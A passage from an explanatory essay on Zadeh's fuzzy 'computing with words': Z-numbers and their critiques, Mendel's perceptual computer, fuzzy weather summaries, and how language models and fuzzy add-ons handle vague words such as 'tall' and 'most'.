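The definition also has a problem that faster computation would not solve. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, two leading researchers on possibility theory, objected that a Z-number does not reduce to the original fuzzy statement when the attached probability is 1. If B is exactly 1, the average degree of membership has to be 1, so "about 45 minutes, with certainty" would mean that the trip always takes exactly 45 minutes.

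Lower reliabilities also produce odd results. A trip that takes 40 minutes on half of all days and 50 minutes on the other half is never far from 45, but its probability of being "about 45" is only 0.5, which "very sure" excludes entirely. A trip that takes 45 minutes on nine days out of ten, and otherwise 5 or 85 minutes equally often, satisfies "very sure" completely. This happens because the formula confuses fit with frequency, treating a value that half fits the word as if it fit fully half the time.

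Dubois and Prade (2018), in *A Fresh Look at Z-numbers*, started again from the case where A and B are both ordinary intervals. Suppose the first trip takes between 40 and 50 minutes with probability at least 0.8. A belief function can represent this by assigning probability to whole ranges without dividing it among the values inside them. The range from 40 to 50 gets 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 goes to the full range of possible times, say 5 to 85 minutes. For the second trip, the range from 25 to 35 gets 0.8 and the range from 10 to 50 gets 0.2.

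If the trips are independent, adding them takes only four steps:

| Ranges added (minutes) | Range of the total | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 40–50 and 25–35 | 65–85 | 0.64 |
| 40–50 and 10–50 | 50–100 | 0.16 |
| 5–85 and 25–35 | 30–120 | 0.16 |
| 5–85 and 10–50 | 15–135 | 0.04 |

The total therefore lies between 65 and 85 minutes with probability at least 0.64, a result that requires no search through distributions. Dubois and Prade suggested two ways to extend this to fuzzy A and B. One slices both fuzzy sets into ordinary intervals and treats the Z-number as a weighted family of the results. The other puts a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each slice of A. Both avoid the problem with certainty and simplify the calculations by changing what a Z-number means, so their answers may differ from those of Aliev's arithmetic.

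### The first decade of applications

Most research after the 2011 paper concerned decision-making. Researchers asked experts to rate alternatives and to state how sure they were of each rating, then used Z-numbers to rank the alternatives. Banerjee and colleagues listed methods for choosing vehicles, suppliers, aircraft alloys and universities, among many other things. A large share of these methods converted the Z-numbers to simpler numbers, losing some of the information that was the reason for using Z-numbers.

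Where the review reported comparisons with simpler methods, the gains were small or hard to interpret. One group used Z-number rules to steer a soccer-playing robot and found that it performed about as well as with ordinary fuzzy rules. Another modelled the effect of Pilates exercises on students' motivation, anxiety and grades. On average, its results did not differ significantly from those of conventional statistics, but they varied less, which the researchers credited to the way Z-numbers handle uncertainty. Smaller variation alone does not show that a method is accurate, since it can be consistently wrong.

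Banerjee and colleagues concluded that the advances up to then had been "theoretical in nature". They put automatic translation between sentences and Z-numbers at the top of their list of unsolved problems, and also asked for studies of whether the results match what people would conclude. Translation easily goes wrong, as in their own rendering of "This picture is absolutely stunning!" as (stunning, absolutely). "Absolutely" strengthens the praise but gives little information about the probability that the picture is stunning. A Z-number also needs a numerical variable, which the sentence does not supply.

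### The perceptual computer

Jerry Mendel, an electrical engineer at the University of Southern California, had a narrower goal than Zadeh's. He wanted a machine that helps people make subjective judgments, using a fixed list of words chosen for one task. He outlined this "perceptual computer" in 2001 and, with Dongrui Wu, described it in full in a 2010 book. Its encoder turns words into fuzzy sets, an engine computes with the sets, and a decoder turns the result into a word, ranking or recommendation.

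Mendel based the membership functions on survey data instead of leaving them to the designer. He asked people to mark where each word begins and ends on a scale, usually from 0 to 10. Their answers differed, so he used type-2 fuzzy sets, which give each value a range of membership degrees instead of a single one. For example, 4 might count as "some" to any degree between 0.6 and 0.9. His best-known codebook covers 32 words and phrases for amounts, from "none to very little" to "maximum amount", with data from 28 people.

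One application advised the editors of a scientific journal on whether to accept a paper, reject it or ask for a rewrite. Reviewers rated the paper's technical merit and presentation in words such as "good" and "adequate", and the system combined the ratings, giving more weight to reviewers with more expertise. As a simplified example with plain intervals, suppose one reviewer chose "good", meaning 6 to 8, and has a weight of 2 to 3, while another chose "adequate", meaning 4 to 6, and has a weight of 1 to 2. The lowest possible weighted average is 5, from the lowest scores with weights of 2 each. The highest is 7.5, from the highest scores with weights of 3 and 1. The system repeats this calculation at each degree of membership before making its recommendation.

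Mendel and his colleagues also built advisers for investment choices and for social judgments, such as how flirtatious a person's behaviour is. Other researchers adapted the method to student peer assessment and to finding weak points in the farming of edible birds' nests in Borneo. Most work on Z-numbers never produced complete systems like these, which take words as input and give words as output. Their fuzzy sets also have a better basis than a designer's guess, because they come from surveys of what people mean by the words. But neither these surveys nor worked examples of the kind Mendel and Wu used for the journal adviser can show that the resulting advice is good.

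### Zadeh's challenge problems

Mohammad Reza Rajati and Mendel later applied the same approach to problems of the kind Zadeh had set, including finding the average height of Swedes. In another, the premise is "probably John is tall" and the question is how probable it is that John is short. They surveyed people about the words in each problem and built fuzzy sets from the answers. They then used numerical methods to carry out the search that the extension principle requires, and picked the word from their vocabulary whose fuzzy set was most similar to the result.

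This shows that a computer can carry out Zadeh's procedure from beginning to end. The search was manageable partly because Rajati and Mendel assumed that heights follow bell curves with plausible means and spreads. As in the earlier Swedes example, that assumption determines much of the answer. They also translated each problem by hand, and the output can't be scored because the problems have no agreed correct answers.

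### Weather forecasts for Galicia

Fuzzy terms were more useful in the opposite direction, from numbers to sentences. Ronald Yager had proposed in 1982 that a computer could summarize data with sentences such as "most of the days were warm". This is much easier than Zadeh's problems, because the data are known and the system only has to check candidate sentences against them. For example, if "most" is fully true from 75 per cent upward and 9 of 12 forecast periods are cloudy, then "most of the period will be cloudy" is fully true.

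Alejandro Ramos-Soto and colleagues at the University of Santiago de Compostela put this idea into practice in GALiWeather, which they built with MeteoGalicia, the weather agency of Galicia in north-western Spain. The agency already produced numerical forecasts for each of the region's more than 300 municipalities, far too many for its staff to describe in writing every day. GALiWeather converts the forecast data into short descriptions using linguistic variables and expressions of time, and a separate language generator turns these descriptions into text.

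A MeteoGalicia meteorologist assessed the forecasts for accuracy and quality of wording, and the agency then put the system into public use. The evidence is limited because the only assessor worked for the organization that commissioned the texts, but the assessment tested actual output on real data. The vocabulary covered little beyond sky, rain, wind and temperature, and the developers fixed the terms and sentence patterns in advance.

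## Zadeh's claim about human-level intelligence and the record of language models

While other researchers built these narrow systems, Zadeh was making a much larger claim. He argued that AI could not reach human-level intelligence with the tools it had, and that computing with words had to be among the new ones. He set out the argument in *From Search Engines to Question Answering Systems* (2006) and again in *Toward Human Level Machine Intelligence* (2008). It consists of three claims:

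- Human-level intelligence requires an understanding of natural language.
- Understanding natural language requires precisiation of meaning.
- Bivalent logic, and the probability theory built on it, cannot provide this.

Few people would dispute the first claim. Zadeh illustrated the second with the instruction "Take a few steps". People follow it easily, but he wrote that a machine cannot execute it until "few" has a precise form. For the third he returned to "most adult Swedes are tall", and held that existing methods could not validly answer how many Swedes are short or how tall Swedes are on average. He also argued that concepts such as relevance, causality, summary and mountain are matters of degree, so nobody could define them accurately in bivalent terms.

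The third claim covers ordinary probability as well as hand-written logical rules. "Probability theory built on bivalent logic" is the ordinary kind, in which an event either happens or does not and only its chance is a matter of degree. Zadeh knew that Google ranked pages by counting links and words, and he considered such statistics an unreliable measure of relevance. Statistical language processing was also well established by then. IBM researchers had been building translation systems from word probabilities since about 1990. A machine that learned to handle language from ordinary probabilities would therefore count directly against Zadeh's argument.

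### The Google tests

In the 2006 paper Zadeh typed a series of queries into Google and rated the results. These are some of them:

| Query | Zadeh's rating |
|---|---|
| Tikhonov regularization | Excellent |
| What is the capital of New York? | Very good |
| What is the population of the capital of New York? | No rating, but no correct answer |
| Distance from Spain's largest city to Portugal's | Poor |
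| What is the number of cars in California? | Poor |
| Age of Chirac's son | Very poor |
| How many Ph.D. degrees in mathematics were granted by European universities in 1986? | Very poor |

Google could find that Albany is the capital of New York, and it could find Albany's population, but it could not combine the two facts. Zadeh called the missing ability deduction. He asked whether existing tools could turn a search engine into a question-answering system, and answered "No".

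The tests accurately reflect the search engines of the time, but they are weak evidence for that answer. Most of the failed queries concern exact facts. A database with one table of capitals and another of populations can answer the Albany question with bivalent logic alone. Google lacked a way to extract such facts from web pages and to recognize which ones a question needed, and these problems had little to do with vagueness. Jacques Chirac, then president of France, had daughters but no known son, so the best reply to that query would have been to point this out. The question about the number of cars in California is a better example for Zadeh, because the state's population limits the answer without determining it.

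His remarks on relevance hold up better. If someone asks how old Vera is, neither "Vera is the same age as Irene" nor "Irene is 65" answers the question alone, but together they do. If the two statements are on different pages, a system that scores each page separately could discard both.

### Watson, taxis and the Turing test

In February 2011, five years after Zadeh's "No", IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful players of the quiz show Jeopardy!. It finished with $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600. Watson generated many candidate answers to each clue, scored the evidence for them, and estimated the probability that each was right, using weights learned from past questions. Its understanding of the clues was uneven, and it answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities". Language models now routinely answer two-step questions like the one about Albany.

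Zadeh had given a longer list of failures in 1999, saying that machines could not drive in heavy traffic, translate as well as a human interpreter, or summarize nontrivial stories. Driving in city traffic was his example of a problem that numerical computing cannot solve. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, and by the spring of 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. Its cars constantly measure distances and speeds with lasers, radar and cameras, which is the approach Zadeh expected to fail. Kosheleva and Kreinovich, in *All We (and LLMs) Need Is Fuzzy*, note that self-driving cars have crashed in situations that even an inexperienced driver could have handled. That is a fair criticism of the cars' reliability, but they still drive in city traffic using the numerical methods Zadeh said could not solve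 that problem.

People now routinely use language models to translate and summarize text. How close a translation comes to a skilled interpreter's still depends on the languages and the text. Zadeh had argued that nobody could define "summary" accurately in bivalent terms. He may have been right, but a model can learn to write summaries from examples without such a definition, much as people do.

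In another version of the 2008 paper, Zadeh wrote that no existing machine could pass the Turing test and that probably none would in the foreseeable future. In this test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to decide which is the person. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 rounds of the test, each lasting up to five minutes, with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. When they instructed the language model GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Popular AI (2026) reports in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* that the study appeared in the journal PNAS in May 2026 and that GPT-5 also passed a version of the test.

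Zadeh's forecast therefore failed within 17 years, although the test is a poor measure of understanding. Without the instruction about personality, GPT-4.5 won only 36 per cent of its games and GPT-4o won 21 per cent, slightly less than the 23 per cent won by ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4o plainly understands more than ELIZA, so the judges must have been responding to something else. They mostly made small talk, and they cited style and conversational flow more often than knowledge or reasoning when explaining their verdicts. The 1999 list is better evidence against Zadeh, because driving and summarizing are useful tasks that a machine cannot do just by sounding human.

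### How a language model handles "tall"

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. Words that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors. The model then revises each vector over many layers, using the words around it. In a step called attention, it gives the other words weights that add up to 1 and mixes in information from them in proportion. In the question about Vera, this lets the model use the "65" attached to Irene when it revises the vector for "Vera". "Tall" can also have different vectors in sentences about jockeys and basketball players. The experiments on "tall and not tall" suggested that people adjust the word's meaning in a similar way, which a fixed membership function cannot do.

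At the end, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training penalizes it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose, to simplify, that writers call a man of 175 cm "tall" in 30 per cent of passages of a certain kind and use another word in the rest. If the model gives "tall" a probability of q, its average penalty is

−0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q)

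This is lowest, at 0.61, when q is 0.3, compared with 0.69 when q is 0.5 and 0.76 when q is 0.1, so training pushes the model towards 0.3. The value 0.3 serves much the same purpose as a degree of membership, but nobody wrote it down, and it changes with the context. Every event in the calculation is bivalent, since the next word either was "tall" or was not.

This is hard to reconcile with Zadeh's third claim. Whether it also refutes the second depends on what counts as precisiation. A robot controlled by a language model has to turn "take a few steps" into a number, perhaps three, and one could call that precisiation. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) proposes a way to measure how models convert such words into numerical actions. But then the second claim is true of every machine that acts on an instruction and gives no reason to prefer fuzzy logic. If precisiation instead means an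 explicit translation into generalized constraints, language models show that a machine can do without it.

A defender of Zadeh could reply that the numbers inside a neural network are all matters of degree. Zadeh had grouped neural networks with fuzzy logic under the name "soft computing". The reply supports his view that rigid true-or-false rules were the wrong basis for handling language, but not his claim about probability, because these networks learn by predicting ordinary bivalent events, which either happen or do not.

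### Cheeseman's objection

The AI researcher Peter Cheeseman had argued two decades earlier that AI did not need fuzzy logic. Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, reviewed the many schemes for reasoning about uncertainty and concluded that "probability is all that is needed". In a second paper that year, *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning*, he argued that fuzzy methods seemed necessary because people took probability to mean only the frequency of repeated events. He held that they are unnecessary if probability instead measures how strongly one should believe a statement in a given context. The statistician Dennis Lindley (1987) went further in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, challenging supporters of other methods to find anything that probability could not do better.

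Zadeh (1985), in *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, answered by asking how likely it is that Mary is not very young, given that it is very likely that she is young. Suppose "very likely" means a probability of 0.9, calculated as for Z-numbers by averaging the degree to which "young" fits each possible age. Zadeh's own tools then give an answer between 0.1 and 0.19. The answer is 0.19 if Mary is certainly of an age that is young to degree 0.9, because "very" squares that degree to 0.81. It is 0.1 if there is a 90 per cent chance that she is fully young and a 10 per cent chance that she is not young at all, because squaring leaves degrees of 1 and 0 unchanged.

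The averaging in this solution is ordinary probability. Fuzzy logic contributes only the membership function and the squaring rule, which Zadeh had called a convention. A probabilist could replace the degree to which "young" fits an age with the probability that a speaker would call a person of that age young, and ask speakers about "very young" instead of squaring. The example therefore does not show that probability is insufficient.

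Language models support Cheeseman's position in practice, since they learn to use vague words from probabilities alone. This does not show whether vagueness is a kind of uncertainty, because a model can predict whether a speaker would call Ann tall without explaining why.

### Vague words in recent models

In 2008 Zadeh called for "an addition to the armamentarium of AI" rather than asking researchers to give up their existing methods, and in *Probability Theory and Fuzzy Logic* (2002) he described the two theories as complementary. So a weaker form of his claim could still be true, that language models need help with vague words and fuzzy logic can provide it.

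The first part has some support. *FRoG* (Li, Sun and Liu, 2024) tested models on 2,044 mathematical word problems, each with a percentage hidden and the answer supplied. The model had to choose the word or phrase closest to the hidden figure. In one problem, an employee's pay falls by 8 per cent, then by 14 per cent, and then by a hidden amount, for a total cut of 35.12 per cent. The hidden cut is 18 per cent, and the choices are "few", "some", "tiny amount" and "small amount". Most models scored between 15 and 30 per cent, and guessing among four options would give 25.

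Most models did much better when Li and colleagues replaced the words with percentages, and the larger models gained the most, so arithmetic was not the main difficulty. But an answer counted as correct only if it was the word whose average strength in a survey of people was closest to the hidden number, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a pay cut of 18 per cent is "some" or a "small amount". The models were also from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current ones.

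Newer tests of words for probability have had more favourable results. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign each of 11 expressions a number from 0 to 100. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and they agreed with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the others higher numbers than people did. "Possible" averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people, who disagree widely among themselves about this word.

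The models were also more consistent than people in one respect. One would expect the values for "likely" and "unlikely" to add up to 100, but they add up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models. Matching human usage is therefore a different goal from being consistent, and a fuzzy system that defined "unlikely" as the mirror image of "likely" would depart further from human usage than the models did.

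Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested whether users can tell from such words when a model is wrong. They compiled the values that people had assigned to 115 expressions in earlier studies, and used them to score the confidence that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 expressed in their answers. The scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems.

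Duan and colleagues then fitted a new value for each expression to the model's record of right and wrong answers. If a model's answers are correct 60 per cent of the time when it uses "likely" alone, the fit moves the value of "likely" towards 0.6. With the fitted values, the words were about as informative as the results of methods that ask the model the same question several times. Like Mendel's surveys, this approach takes the meanings of words from data, but it gives each word one ordinary probability instead of a fuzzy set.

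Models have more trouble when one quantifier appears inside another. On *Q-COMP* (2026), a set of 14,160 test items, performance dropped sharply as the nesting became deeper. Models had particular difficulty with certain quantifiers, including "all" and "none", which are not vague. At least part of the problem therefore lies in combining quantifiers, and better definitions of vague words would not remove it.

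### What fuzzy logic adds

Zhang and Alanwar (2026), in *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer*, tried to solve this problem with Zadeh's tools. To open language models they added a component that estimates a proportion from the text and compares it with eight membership functions, from "none" to "all", whose positions the system learns. For "most of most students", the component multiplies the two proportions, as Zadeh's syllogism did. With "most" centred on 0.78, the result is about 0.61, which they consider closer to "some" than to "most".

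On 900 nested examples, a small model with this component averaged 31.2 per cent. The same model scored 25.4 per cent when Zhang and Alanwar trained it conventionally and added the multiplication afterwards, and 16.4 per cent when it had only the text. These figures somewhat overstate the component's advantage, because each system's own membership functions determined which answers counted as correct. When the labels were based on a survey of people, the component's lead over the conventional version with multiplication fell from about six points to under four. On single quantifiers, the component made almost no difference.

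When Zhang and Alanwar supplied the true proportion, the component scored 100 per cent, but its design guarantees that score because the answers were judged by its own definitions. It scored 31 per cent when it had to get the proportion from the sentence. Most of the errors therefore arise before the fuzzy calculation begins. PNL had the same weakness, because its rules worked only after a person had translated the sentence.

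The gains elsewhere are also small. *Fuzzy logic in large language models* (2026) reviewed 70 studies published between November 2022 and June 2026 and found that accuracy improved by 1.5 to 3.0 per cent and that models invented substantially fewer facts. More than half of the studies combined a language model with fuzzy rules, and only three changed the attention step inside the model. None of the 70 examined causal reasoning, although causality was one of Zadeh's main examples of a concept that needs fuzzy logic. The review also lists extra computation and rapidly growing numbers of rules as obstacles to large-scale use. Gains of this size can be worthwhile, but they are not the change of paradigm that Zadeh thought human-level intelligence would require.

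Researchers in text generation have rarely been convinced that they need fuzzy sets. *On modeling vagueness and uncertainty in data-to-text systems through fuzzy sets* (2017) noted that nobody had clearly justified using them even to turn data into text, as GALiWeather did. Kosheleva and Kreinovich concede that few people who work on language models try fuzzy methods, but think this is a mistake. They estimate that the models lack about 80 per cent of what an ideal system would have, and that fuzzy knowledge could supply about 78 per cent.

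The two figures have little to do with each other. The first comes from a study in which language models' predictions of gold and other precious-metal prices had a correlation of only about 20 per cent with the real ones. Most people with plenty of common sense could not predict the price of gold either. The second comes from dividing a membership function into nine levels of confidence and calculating how much of the total lies below full certainty. Kosheleva and Kreinovich also assume that language models use only precise facts, but the models learn from ordinary text, which is full of vague statements. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to incorporate fuzzy knowledge into the models.

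In *Synthetic Data and Generative AI Methods*, Christian Servin, Kosheleva and Kreinovich more promisingly suggest asking a generative model for examples of a vague concept, such as simulated patients with high blood pressure. Medical students could learn from the examples and come to share an understanding of the term without anyone assigning numbers to it. Servin and colleagues see this as a way to fulfil Zadeh's dream of computing with words. One risk is that students would learn the model's usage instead of doctors' usage, and the results for "possible" show that the two can differ. The proposal also keeps the intermediate numbers that Kreinovich thought Zadeh wanted to eliminate, because a language model does arithmetic on billions of numbers between taking in words and producing them.
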